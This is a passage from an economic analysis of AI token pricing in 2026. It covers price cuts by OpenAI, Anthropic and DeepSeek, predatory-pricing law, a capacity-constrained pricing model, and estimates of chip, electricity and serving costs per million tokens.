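Chinese prices did eventually rise for a while, in early 2026, but another round of cuts followed. DeepSeek cut the price of V4-Pro by 75% in late May, and the phone maker Xiaomi then cut its prices by up to 99%, according to *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. An unnamed insider told the newspaper that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity. That would be almost exactly the Bertrand outcome, but DeepSeek raised its prices steeply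 in August.

### OpenAI and Anthropic, June to December 2026

American laboratories had mostly stayed out of this. In June 2026 OpenAI was considering large price cuts because it expected Anthropic to make them, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Weighs Significant Price Cuts in Rivalry With Anthropic* (2026). OpenAI had lost business customers to Anthropic, and both companies were preparing to go public. This reasoning follows Bertrand's model of price competition, in which a seller that expects a rival to undercut it does better to cut its price first.

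The table gives the main prices that followed, in dollars per million tokens. Most come from Woolf's timeline, and the last row comes from the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

| Date (2026) | Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5.00 | $0.50 | $30.00 |
| 26 June | GPT-5.6 Luna | $1.00 | $0.10 | $6.00 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
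| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, new price | $0.20 | $0.02 | $1.20 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, promotion | $4.00 | $0.40 | $20.00 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $0.25 | $50.00 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $1.00 | $50.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | $2.00 | $0.20 | $10.00 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 |
| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |
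| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 |

Six days after Anthropic released Opus 5, which came close to the performance of Fable 5 at half the price, OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%. That day it also cut the price of Terra, its middle model, by 20%, and left Sol's unchanged. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) noted that the Luna cut came three weeks after the model went on general sale, whereas price cuts often come months after a launch. OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost per task suggests a reason, as Woolf observes that Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro without the cut.

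Rolfes argued on 20 July that there was no price war among the top models, only at the bottom. He said he would be wrong if OpenAI or Anthropic cut a flagship's price by 15% or more before 31 August. On 21 August OpenAI cut Sol's input price by 20% and its output price by a third, in a promotion that would run until at least 21 November, according to *Sol now costs over 20% less*, a post on its developer forum. A promotion isn't quite a new list price, but the distinction hardly matters, because a month later OpenAI replaced Sol with a model at half the promotional price.

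On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other. A week later OpenAI halved the price of cached input on its new Sol to 5% of the fresh input price, matching the ratio on Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Sol's output price had fallen by two thirds in three months. By October OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026).

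The cuts reached the most expensive models last. In November, OpenAI's new Astra was 20% cheaper than the version released in September, and by 5 December Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had the same input and output prices as Astra. The small models, Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, are also priced the same. Identical list prices could result from Bertrand competition or from sellers watching each other and settling for a comfortable margin.

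Average prices fell further than most list prices. Phillips reported in October that an index from the data firm Silicon Data had fallen 54% from its late-May peak of $2.07, to less than $1 per million tokens. Some of the drop came from customers moving to cheaper models and agents using more cached input, so the index overstates how much sellers cut the price of any one model.

### Selling below cost to drive out rivals

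These cuts may be predatory pricing, in which a rich company sells below cost until its rivals give up, then raises prices and earns back more than it lost. 降噪NoNoise (2026) comes close to this argument in *大模型的价格战，打到硅谷了*, an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu. 降噪NoNoise argues that switching models gets expensive once a company has built its work around one, so laboratories cut prices now to win customers before they settle on a model. 降噪NoNoise expects laboratories to compete on how long they can bear losses, until only a few sellers are left.

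The leading American case is Brooke Group v. Brown & Williamson, which the Supreme Court decided in 1993. The cigarette maker Liggett sold cheap generic cigarettes. Its larger competitor Brown & Williamson undercut them to force Liggett's prices up, selling at a loss according to Liggett. The Court required proof that the price was below an appropriate measure of the seller's costs, and that the seller had a real prospect of recouping the loss later through higher prices. Liggett lost on the second requirement because Brown & Williamson had only about 12% of the market. It could have recouped its losses only if the other big cigarette makers had also kept their prices high, and the Court didn't find enough evidence that they would.

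The Court left open which measure of cost to use. Lower courts often use average variable cost, which is the costs that rise and fall with output, divided by the number of units sold. This excludes training, so a laboratory can lose billions overall while its prices stay above average variable cost. Chips are harder to classify. A seller that rents them by the hour can treat the rent as a variable cost, while a seller that owns them has mostly fixed costs. The same $0.50 price for the same tokens might then be below cost for a company that rents chips and above cost for one that owns them.

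Rolfes's estimate of losses on the lowest-priced models wouldn't settle the matter in court. He puts the serving cost of a frontier model at $6 to $8 per million output tokens and applies the midpoint, $7, to every model on his list. That gives Luna a margin of about -17% at its launch price of $6. At the July price of $1.20, OpenAI would lose nearly $6 on every million output tokens. But Luna is a small model, and small models cost much less to run than frontier models, so the estimated loss comes mostly from assuming that Luna costs as much to serve as a frontier model.

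Chinese law is stricter on paper. The Price Law of 1997 forbids selling below cost to squeeze out competitors or monopolise a market, whether or not the seller could recoup the loss. The Anti-Monopoly Law also forbids dominant firms to sell below cost without a valid reason. Since 2025 the government has campaigned against "involution", its word for competition so fierce that nobody earns a profit. In July 2025 regulators published a draft amendment to the Price Law with clearer standards for identifying below-cost sales. A change to the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since 15 October 2025, bars online platforms from making their merchants sell below cost. That rule wouldn't stop a laboratory from cutting the price of its own model, though it might restrain a cloud marketplace that pressed other model makers to match its prices.

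The weak point of the predation argument for tokens is recouping the losses. A rival's published model remains available after the rival is driven out of business. If DeepSeek closed tomorrow, any host could still serve V4. Suppose a laboratory spends $1 to serve a million tokens and sells them for $0.50 for a year. If hosts then offer a comparable open-weight model at $1, and switching costs customers the equivalent of $0.20 per million tokens, the laboratory can charge at most $1.20. It would have to sell two and a half times as many tokens as it subsidised to recover its losses. If switching costs less than that, it would have to sell even more and may never recover them.

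This protection weakens over time, because a published model does not change while the best models improve. If price wars bankrupted the companies that publish open weights, the survivors could charge more for any model better than the last free release. Hosts would also need enough chips to serve the extra customers.

The laboratories might also recoup their losses on products other than tokens. The legal scholar Lina Khan, who later chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, argued in 2017 that the American test for predatory pricing misses companies that lose money on one product and earn it back on another. An AI company could do this with the agent software it installs in its customers' offices, which Rolfes thinks is much harder to replace than a model. But this strategy works only if customers find it hard to switch, whereas a race to the bottom depends on easy switching. Both can happen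 only if customers move freely now and get stuck later, as NoNoise expects. Customers' spending shifts with each new model, which suggests that few were stuck by the autumn of 2026.

### Cheaper models behind the cuts

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that they are passing on savings, and many of the price cuts did come with new models. Rolfes estimates that serving costs fall by a factor of two to three with each generation. GPT-6 Sol cut the original input price of GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of 2.5 and the output price by a factor of three, so by his estimate engineering could account for most of the cut. The 20% cut from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 is much smaller than the fall in serving costs he estimates.

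Luna is different, because OpenAI cut the price fivefold without changing the model. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cut to better models and software. It reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's work on OpenAI's own code helped to reduce the cost of serving by 20%, and that Sol's experiments made token generation more than 15% more efficient. If the two gains are separate and both apply to Luna, they lower its cost by about 30%. That is slightly less than the third OpenAI would need to break even if Luna's launch margin was 70%. On those assumptions, Luna roughly breaks even, and most of the price cut came out of OpenAI's margin.

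Competition and lower costs can both contribute to the same price cut. Anthropic was apparently keeping much of its savings in the spring, until competition from OpenAI and the Chinese laboratories forced it to share them with customers. A price war that only passes on savings can last as long as engineers keep finding more. It becomes unsustainable when the remaining margin no longer covers the cost of training, and sellers then need outside money to continue.

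Rolfes says he will consider it confirmed that the financing is fragile if, by the start of 2027, a private credit fund with loans to AI companies reports losses or tighter terms on debt backed by chips. He would take a second large bond issue backed by chips, on terms as good as those Anthropic got in June, as evidence against that view.

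## The view that scarce chips and power set the price

Bertrand's price war happens only if the cheapest seller has enough machines to serve every customer. In 2026 some of the largest sellers said they didn't. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said Amazon would fall short of demand in 2026 and probably in 2027, and Sundar Pichai called Alphabet "supply constrained". The investor Tunguz collected both remarks in an August blog post. People who hold the third view conclude that the cost of serving a token sets only its minimum price. Above that minimum, the price depends on how many tokens the industry can produce and how much customers want them.

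### What Huang, Altman and Liang said

Jensen Huang made this argument most often while he was chief executive of Nvidia, a post he has since resigned (Wheatley, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, 2026). In his keynote of 16 March 2026, he said that a one-gigawatt data centre can never become a two-gigawatt one, so its owner can earn more only by getting more tokens out of each watt (NVIDIA, *Transcript*, 2026). He added that OpenAI and Anthropic would have higher revenues if they could get more capacity. In June he shortened the point about watts to "throughput per watt is revenues" (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

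In an example from the keynote, Huang divided a gigawatt equally among four grades of service, from free to premium. He concluded that Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips, which he was selling, would bring in about five times as much revenue from that gigawatt as the previous generation, Blackwell. The calculation holds token prices fixed while output grows severalfold, which is reasonable for one small seller but not for a whole industry buying the same chips.

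In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". He made this conditional on automated production of data centres, with robots eventually building the chip factories too. Chips would then be plentiful and electricity would be the main remaining expense, so the forecast is weak evidence about prices in 2026. Altman comes closer to the scarcity view in the Conversations with Tyler interview *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, where he explains why energy is the binding constraint on building chips.

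*Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (Trivium China, 2026) describes a transcript, leaked on 23 July, of remarks that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly made at an investor meeting in May 2026. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript when Zhang reported on it that day in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. In the transcript, Liang blames the gap between Chinese and American AI on a lack of computing power. He says DeepSeek wants as many chips as it can get at a reasonable price, and that its partner Huawei can't make enough of them.

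This is mostly a statement about training. For sales, though, Liang expects demand, not compute, to be the eventual limit on DeepSeek's business, according to Wu's English version in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng's Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point* (2026). A shortage of training chips can still affect token prices, because a chip that is serving customers can't train the next model. But Liang's remarks are weaker evidence that scarcity sets the price than the headlines about the transcript suggest.

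### Two inputs, one limit

A data centre needs both chips and electricity, and it can't make up for a lack of one with more of the other. Its output is the smaller of two numbers:

output = the smaller of (chips × tokens per chip) and (megawatts × tokens per megawatt)

Suppose a company owns 60,000 accelerators that can each serve 3 million tokens an hour, or 180 billion in total. Each accelerator has an all-in power of 2 kilowatts, which includes its share of the electricity for servers, network and cooling. If the site has a 100-megawatt connection, it can run only 50,000 accelerators, so it serves 150 billion tokens an hour and 10,000 accelerators sit idle. Buying more of the same chips would not increase output. Another 20 megawatts would add 30 billion tokens an hour, but any power beyond that would be useless without more chips.

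This company therefore gains nothing from an extra unit of the plentiful input, while an extra unit of the scarce one is worth all the profit on the tokens it makes possible. Which input is scarce also affects whether old chips stay in use. A company short of power will unplug a working chip to make room for one that serves more tokens per watt, but a company short of chips will keep every working chip running.

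In the March keynote, Huang said cloud prices were rising for Ampere, a chip generation Nvidia had started shipping some six years earlier, and presented this as a sign of the chip's long life. But Ampere produces far fewer tokens per watt than Blackwell, so its rising price suggests a shortage of chips more than a shortage of power. Which of the two is scarcer probably differs by country. In the leaked transcript, Liang describes China as having the most electricity and too few chips.

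### What happens to the price

Suppose customers buy 120 − 10P billion tokens a day when the price is P dollars per million tokens. Two sellers of equal size offer the same model, and each has a marginal cost of $1 per million tokens.

If each seller can serve 30 billion tokens a day, their joint capacity is 60 billion, but customers would want 110 billion at $1. The price therefore rises to $6, where demand is 120 − 60 = 60 billion. The $5 above marginal cost is scarcity rent, the part of a price that exists only because capacity is limited. If joint capacity rises to 70 billion, the price falls to $5.

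Neither seller gains by changing its price from $5. At that price, each sells all of its 35 billion tokens and earns $140,000 a day above marginal cost. A seller that cut its price to $4.50 would earn less, because it has no machines to serve the extra customers. If it instead raised its price to $5.50, total demand would fall to 65 billion tokens. Its rival would still sell 35 billion, leaving 30 billion for the seller that raised its price, which would earn $135,000.

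With more capacity, prices are no longer stable. Suppose each seller can serve 50 billion tokens. The price that would sell everything is $2, at which each earns $50,000. But a seller that raises its price to $4 can still sell 30 billion tokens to customers its rival can't serve, and earns $90,000. The rival then raises its price to just under $4, the first seller undercuts it, and they keep undercutting each other down to $2.80. At that price, selling all 50 billion tokens also earns $90,000, so one of them goes back to $4 and the cycle restarts.

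| Capacity of each seller (billion tokens a day) | Price per million tokens | Scarcity rent |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | $6 | $5 |
| 35 | $5 | $4 |
| 36.7 | $4.67, the lowest stable price above marginal cost | $3.67 |
| 50 | moves between $2.80 and $4 | $1.80 to $3 |
| 110 | $1 | none |

When each seller can serve all 110 billion tokens that customers want at $1, the price falls to $1 and Bertrand's result returns.

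The theory behind this example comes from Kreps and Scheinkman's 1983 paper, *Quantity precommitment and Bertrand competition yield Cournot outcomes*, which studies two firms that first choose how much capacity to build and then compete on price. When capacity is small, both firms charge the price at which they sell all of it. When capacity is in a middle range, each firm picks its price at random from an interval ($2.80 to $4 in this example), so that its rival can't reliably undercut it.

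Their main result is that, in the first stage, firms that expect a price war build little enough capacity to avoid it. Suppose capacity costs $2 for every million tokens it can serve, on top of the $1 marginal cost. Each seller then does best to build 30 billion tokens a day of capacity, and the price settles at $6, twice the total cost of $3. If one seller built 40 billion instead, the price would fall to $5, and its daily profit after paying for capacity would drop from $90,000 to $80,000. So two sellers of identical products can keep a large margin without colluding, even though they compete on price. With eight sellers choosing capacity in this way, the price would be $4.

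The example also shows where Huang's slogan goes wrong. If one seller goes from 30 to 40 billion tokens a day while its rival stays at 30, the price falls from $6 to $5. The first seller's daily revenue rises from $180,000 to $200,000, but its rival's falls from $180,000 to $150,000, so their combined revenue drops from $360,000 to $350,000. More throughput raises the industry's revenue only if demand also grows or customers respond more strongly to lower prices than they do here.

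The model depends on which customers the cheaper seller serves first. Kreps and Scheinkman assume it serves those who value the product most, and they warn that this assumption matters. If the cheaper seller serves customers at random instead, some who would pay a high price are left for the more expensive seller. The $6 price is then slightly unstable, because a seller could earn $151,250 instead of $150,000 by raising its price to $6.50.

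The model also treats capacity as fixed once the firms have built it. A company that sells tokens can sometimes rent more chips within days, which moves the market closer to Bertrand's model, but it can't do so in a shortage. Kreps and Scheinkman called it "witless to argue in the abstract" about which model is right, since that depends on the details of each market.

### Queues, usage limits and peak hours

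Sellers don't always let the price rise. If the two sellers with 60 billion tokens of capacity kept their price at $4, customers would ask for 80 billion and a quarter would go unserved. The sellers would have to ration their capacity by making everyone wait, slowing everyone's answers down, capping each customer's usage or refusing new customers.

Subscriptions make such limits almost unavoidable. After the flat monthly fee, each extra token is free to the subscriber, and at a price of zero, customers in the example want 120 billion tokens a day, twice what the sellers can produce. Scarcity also raises the real cost of serving subscribers. On a full machine, each extra token for a subscriber displaces one the seller could have sold for $6 per million, so the seller has good reason to cap cheap plans before it turns away customers who pay by the token.

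Raising prices is also a poor way to ration tokens when customers barely respond to price. In the leaked transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek could double its price and token use would barely change. If a 1% price rise reduced usage by only 0.1%, a seller would have to raise its price about ninefold to cut usage by a fifth, and few would risk that. A usage limit could achieve the same cut within hours. Liang also says that DeepSeek once set a model's price fairly high because it feared too much demand, then later cut it to a quarter of that level, which suggests that the fear was exaggerated.

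Demand also varies over the day while capacity stays the same. Suppose the example describes daytime, and at night customers want only 40 − 10P billion tokens. Either seller could then serve the whole market alone, so the night price falls to $1 and together they sell 30 billion tokens. The day price stays at $6. Daytime customers pay for all the capacity, which makes sense because the sellers would need only half as much without them.

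A single price for the whole day would leave machines idle at night and turn customers away during the day. At $3, daytime customers would ask for 90 billion tokens and get 60 billion, while night customers would buy only 10 billion. Sellers would serve 70 billion tokens a day, compared with 90 billion under separate prices. Separate prices also give customers who can wait a reason to move their work to the night, which reduces peak demand. Electricity companies have long charged this way, and DIGITIMES's *DeepSeek V4 introduces utility-style AI pricing* (2026) compared the two when DeepSeek announced its peak rates. DeepSeek said it wanted "to allocate resources more reasonably", according to Fortune.

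### Who collects the rent

The company that sells the tokens collects the $5 of scarcity rent from customers but may not keep it. If many sellers offer similar models and all of them need chips, they will bid up chip rents until most of the $5 goes to whoever owns the chips. The chip owner may then have to pay much of it to the chip maker when it buys its next machines. When power is the limit, the owner of a site with a large grid connection is in the strongest position.

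Nvidia's data-centre business brought in $107.6 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, and its gross margin across the company was 74.8%, according to the press release reprinted in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026). Only part of that profit is scarcity rent, since Nvidia's chips and software would command a premium even without a shortage. Lockwood (2026), in *GTC 2026 recap*, objects that Huang's revenue per gigawatt leaves out the cost of building and equipping the site. He also notes that Nvidia tends to price chips by their value to the buyer, so Vera Rubin chips could cost close to five times as much per watt as Blackwell ones. That would absorb most of the fivefold gain in Huang's example.

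Nvidia apparently doesn't capture all the rent from scarce chips, though. Huang told his audience in March that they couldn't find a GPU if they tried. Buyers queue for a product only when it costs less than it is worth to them, so those who get an allocation keep part of the rent.

What a company pays for chips also depends on when it signed its lease. A company that leased chips for a year at $3 an hour, just before rents rose by 40%, pays $1.20 an hour less than a rival that signs today. It can keep the difference as profit or use it to undercut the rival.

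A laboratory can also keep the rent if its model does something others can't, because customers can't switch to a rival. Nishball and colleagues argued in May that the gains from AI were shifting towards the model laboratories. According to Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting*, Liang told investors that model companies can't take most of the profit, because they differ only in cost and in how soon they get there. His claim fits DeepSeek better than Anthropic, because he gives his models away.

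### Capacity is not a fixed number of tokens

One objection is that the engineering gains behind the low-cost view keep raising what each chip and each megawatt can produce. On DeepSeek's R1 model, Blackwell chips serve up to 50 times as many tokens per megawatt as the previous generation, according to NVIDIA's *Scaling Token Factory Revenue and AI Efficiency by Maximizing Performance per Watt*. Customers also want finished work more than tokens, and a model that completes a task with half as many tokens lets the same chips do twice as much work.

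Defenders of the scarcity view can reply that capacity is still fixed on any given day, and that over a year the price depends on whether capacity or demand grows faster. Suppose better software raises the output of the two sellers' chips by 75%, from 60 to 105 billion tokens a day, while demand grows by half at every price, to 180 − 15P. The price falls from $6 to $5. Each chip now serves 1.75 million tokens for every million it served before, and the scarcity rent on each million falls from $5 to $4. The chip therefore earns $7 in scarcity rent for every $5 it used to earn. Token prices have fallen by a sixth while the value of a chip has risen by 40%, the same combination as in 2026.

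This defends the view but makes it harder to test, because scarcity can explain almost any token price if demand can grow by any amount. Chip rents help to test it, since a glut of capacity would lower them along with token prices. The behaviour of individual sellers is a better test. A sold-out seller gains nothing by cutting its price, because it has no machines to serve the customers it would attract.

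OpenAI's 80% cut to the price of Luna is hard to reconcile with the view that scarce chips and power set the price. The efficiency gains OpenAI reported would have let the same chips serve perhaps 40% more tokens, which is far too little to explain the cut. Luna may use such a small share of OpenAI's chips that extra customers hardly matter, or OpenAI may have accepted a lower margin to compete with DeepSeek. In either case, a chip shortage did not set Luna's price.

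## What a million tokens costs to serve, and how much of that is electricity

Under the scarcity view, a token price can't stay below serving cost for long. Serving cost depends on what a chip costs per hour and how many tokens it serves in that hour. The hourly cost is easier to estimate.

### The hourly cost of a chip

*Beyond Benchmarks* splits the hourly cost of a chip that a company owns into three parts:

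- depreciation = purchase price ÷ (years of use × 8,760 hours × utilisation)
- power = kilowatts × PUE × electricity price
- maintenance = purchase price × 3% ÷ 8,760 hours

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is all the electricity a data centre uses divided by the electricity its computers use. At a PUE of 1.5, a data centre uses another half kilowatt-hour on cooling and losses for each kilowatt-hour its computers use.

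The worked example is Nvidia's A800, a chip for the Chinese market that costs 120,000 yuan (about $17,000), lasts three years and draws 0.4 kilowatts. The example assumes a PUE of 1.5 and an electricity price of 1 yuan (14 cents) per kilowatt-hour. Depreciation is 64 cents an hour, power 8 cents and maintenance 6 cents. The total before rounding is 79 cents, and electricity is 11% of it. Depending on the chip's purchase price, the total ranges from 51 to 99 cents. These figures assume that the chip runs around the clock. At 70% utilisation, each useful hour costs about $1.13.

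The same formula gives a total of $1.59 to $2.41 per chip per hour for a newer machine, Nvidia's GB200 system, which has 72 chips in one rack. SemiAnalysis puts the system's full price, with networking and storage, at about $3.9 million, or $54,000 per chip. Each chip draws 1.2 kilowatts, or about 2 kilowatts all-in. American industrial customers pay 7 to 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, according to *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026). At 8 cents, each chip uses 16 cents of electricity an hour, and maintenance adds 19 cents. Depreciation adds $2.06 an hour if the rack lasts three years and $1.24 if it lasts five, so the chip's lifespan affects the total far more than the electricity price does.

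Professional estimates fall in the same range. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeekv4 Pro 0813 1.6T · Performance per Dollar* lists what each chip cost a very large cloud company to own and run in July 2026. The GB200 cost $1.86 an hour, the older H100 $1.17, the newer GB300 $2.31, the Vera Rubin chip $3.61 and Google's seventh-generation TPU $1.03. Nvidia's figure for the GB300 is higher, at $2.65, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Wants Everyone To Rethink AI TCO*.

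### Electricity as a share of the bill

Electricity costs 16 cents an hour, about 9% of the GB200's hourly cost and 7% of the GB300's. If the electricity price doubled, the GB300 would cost $2.47 an hour instead of $2.31, and a million tokens would cost 7% more to serve.

Electricity is a smaller share of the cost for a company that rents its chips. An H100 draws 0.7 kilowatts, or about 1.2 including its share of overhead, if that overhead is proportional to the GB200's. The electricity costs just under 10 cents an hour, or 8% of the owner's hourly cost of $1.17. SemiAnalysis put the rent for an H100 at $2.82 an hour in March 2026, and rents rose for most of the year. Electricity was at most 3.4% of that rent, and 1.4% of the $6.98 an hour that Patil paid Azure.

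The electricity bill is the same in each case. The rent also has to cover unrented hours, sales and support, and the landlord's profit, including any scarcity rent. So doubling the electricity price would raise the rent on an H100 by about 3% if the landlord passed on the full increase. In a shortage, the landlord may already be charging as much as customers will pay, and then the extra 10 cents comes out of its profit.

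A smaller company pays more for everything. CloudRift's *The True Cost of GPU Ownership*, a guide from a company that rents out chips, estimates the running costs of eight-chip servers. The following per-chip figures are those estimates divided by eight.

| Dollars per chip per hour | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Cost of capital | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Colocation (space in someone else's data centre) | 0.32 | 0.45 |
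| Electricity | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Spare parts | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Network, insurance and other fixed costs | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total | 1.91 | 2.68 |

Electricity is about 12% of the total cost for both chips. The colocation fee is larger, and both charges rise by 40% from the H100 to the B200, so the data centre apparently charges by the kilowatt. Electricity and colocation together make up 29% of the cost. A company's spending on power therefore looks much bigger if it includes the building and the grid connection, which may be hard to get at any price.

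In an earlier article on the H100, SemiAnalysis called hosting costs "minor" for AI servers and said an inefficient data centre matters much more for ordinary servers, because their hardware is cheaper. Even an operator that had an inefficient data centre and borrowed at 13% interest could run an H100 for $1.525 an hour.

### Why faster answers cost more

The number of tokens a chip serves in an hour varies far more than its hourly cost, and depends mostly on how fast each customer gets an answer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) uses the speed of the hardware to calculate how tokens served per hour relate to response speed.

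In the simplest case, one chip runs a dense model on short texts. For each pass, the chip has to read all the weights from memory once, however many requests are in the batch. It also has to do two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per weight for each request. If the chip can read and calculate at the same time, then

time per pass = the larger of (bytes of weights ÷ memory speed) and (2 × number of weights × requests ÷ arithmetic speed)

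Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights of two bytes each, and an H100 reads those 16 GB at 3.3 terabytes a second, which takes 4.85 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one request takes 0.016 milliseconds, so with a single request in the batch, the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. With about 300 requests, reading and arithmetic take equally long. Erdil calls this the optimal batch size, and it doesn't depend on the size of the model.

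At $2 an hour for the chip, a million tokens costs $2.69 with one request in the batch and just under one cent with 300. Each customer gets about 206 tokens a second either way. Adding a 301st request slows everyone down without lowering the cost per token, so a seller with more customers should start a second machine.

In this simple case, speed and cost conflict only above 206 tokens a second. To go faster, the seller has to split the weights over several chips so that each has less to read. The chips must exchange results about four times in every layer of the language model, and each exchange takes some microseconds even when there is hardly any data to send. Past a certain number of chips, the exchanges add more time than the faster reading saves. In the simple version of Erdil's model, Llama 3 8B reaches at most 966 tokens a second, on 11 chips, at about three times the lowest possible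 cost per token.

Real costs rise much more steeply than that. The amount of data in each exchange grows with the batch, and in Erdil's full model the chips can't read or calculate while they wait for the exchange to finish. A seller that wants speed has to shrink the batch far below 300, which leaves only a few customers to split the cost of the whole machine.

Long texts raise the cost per token, because the chip has to read each request's KV cache separately, however large the batch. Mistral Large 2, a dense model, stores about 360 kilobytes per token of context, so with 100,000 tokens of context the chip reads 36 GB to produce one token. On an H100 at $2 an hour, that reading alone costs $6.06 per million output tokens. DeepSeek-V3 stores a sixth as much per token, which lowers the cost to about $1. DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes per token, which would lower it to about 1.5 cents.

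The model also implies that an input token should cost about a third as much as an output token, because a well-run H100 serving Llama 3 70B uses only about 17% of its arithmetic capacity in decode, while Erdil expects at least 50% in prefill. For ordinary speeds, he estimates that output tokens cost three to five times as much as input tokens. DeepSeek charges three times as much for output as for input, and Anthropic charges five times as much, so both price ratios could plausibly reflect costs.

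Erdil estimates that serving DeepSeek-V3 on H100s costs $1.10 per million tokens at 116 tokens a second, the speed he thinks customers would choose. The choice of speed is the weakest part of the work. To match what real hosts offered, he had to assume that the value of a token rises with roughly the cube of the speed at which it arrives, so customers would pay about eight times as much for a token that arrives twice as fast. He says his predictions need no "fudge factors", but this exponent is close to being one.

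### Measured costs at different speeds

Benchmarks confirm the steep rise. In one test in SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* (2026), speeding up each user's stream about tenfold, from about 25 to 260 tokens a second, cut each chip's output to about a thirtieth, from about 5,900 tokens a second to 200.

SemiAnalysis also measured DeepSeek V4 Pro with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000, and converted the results into dollars at the large owner's hourly cost. The figures are costs per token, counting input and output tokens together.

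| Tokens per second for each user | B200, per million tokens | GB300, per million tokens | Conversations at once on the GB300 system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66 | $0.073 | $0.065 | about 1,026 |
| 120 | $0.315 | $0.165 | about 320 |
| 173 | $0.795 | $0.717 | about 29 |

On the GB300, answers that arrive 2.6 times as fast cost 11 times as much. Cost also rises faster than speed for Moonshot's Kimi models. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar*, the cost on a GB200 rises from $0.06 at 64 tokens a second to $0.70 at 141. The newest chips help most at middling speeds. Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026) found in *InferenceX v2* that a GB200 running DeepSeek's R1 produced nearly three times as many tokens as a B200 at 60 tokens a second, but had almost no advantage at 130, because a small batch fits on eight chips and gains nothing from a rack of 72.

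These costs are far below what DeepSeek charges. If an output token costs three times as much as an input token, the $0.065 figure works out to about 5 cents per million input tokens and 16 cents per million output tokens. If the machines were busy only a third of the time, the costs would rise to 16 and 48 cents. DeepSeek's off-peak prices in September were 66 cents and $1.98, about four times those higher costs.

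That comparison somewhat understates DeepSeek's costs, because it uses the hourly cost of a very large American cloud company, and DeepSeek can't buy the same chips freely. SemiAnalysis also warns that, for systems that run prefill and decode on separate machines, its method counts only one group of chips, which can make a token look cheaper than it is. Even if the true cost were twice the estimate, though, it would still be below the price.

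Guaranteeing speed in a contract raises a seller's cost per token even when its machines are busy. Patil looked for the cheapest way to serve each model while giving 99% of customers their first token within 0.3 seconds and each later token within 0.05 seconds. Without those limits, Llama 3.1 8B cost $0.31 per million output tokens, but at that load the slowest 1% of customers waited more than seven seconds for the first token. Meeting the limits raised the cost from $0.31 to $0.37 for Llama 3.1 8B and from $0.87 to $1.67 for Mixtral 8x7B.

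### Costs on rented chips

A host that rents its chips has higher costs than the owners in the benchmark. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, published on 7 September 2026 by Ornn, a firm that tracks the price of computing, combines published speeds with short-term rents from 1 September for two open-weight models. Llama-2-70B is a dense model from 2023, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is a mixture of experts that uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token. The costs are in dollars per million output tokens.

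| Model and use | A100 | H100 | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B, full use | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Llama-2-70B, ordinary use | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.39 |
| gpt-oss-120b, full use | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| gpt-oss-120b, ordinary use | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.98 | 0.47 |

"Full use" means that all the requests are waiting in advance and the chip never pauses. In ordinary use, requests arrive when customers send them and the seller keeps some capacity free. On every chip, ordinary use costs 2.4 to 3.1 times as much as full use, a bigger difference than most of those between chips.

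Serving gpt-oss-120b costs less than half as much on the A100, a chip from 2020, as on the H100. Ornn takes this as a sign that old chips keep their value. The evidence for this comparison is thin because the two results come from outside tests with different software set-ups, and a badly tuned H100 would produce the same pattern. Ornn's A100 figures for Llama-2-70B are estimates, not measurements. Some of the ordinary-use figures were also rescaled from another benchmark, so they don't guarantee any particular speed.

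The costs cover only chip rent, not staff or storage. Both models are also much lighter than those that laboratories sell as their best. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses about ten times as many parameters per token as gpt-oss-120b. The table is therefore a poor guide to the cost of serving Claude Fable or GPT-6.2 Astra, whose sizes and costs are known only inside the companies.

### Are DeepSeek's prices close to the cost of electricity?

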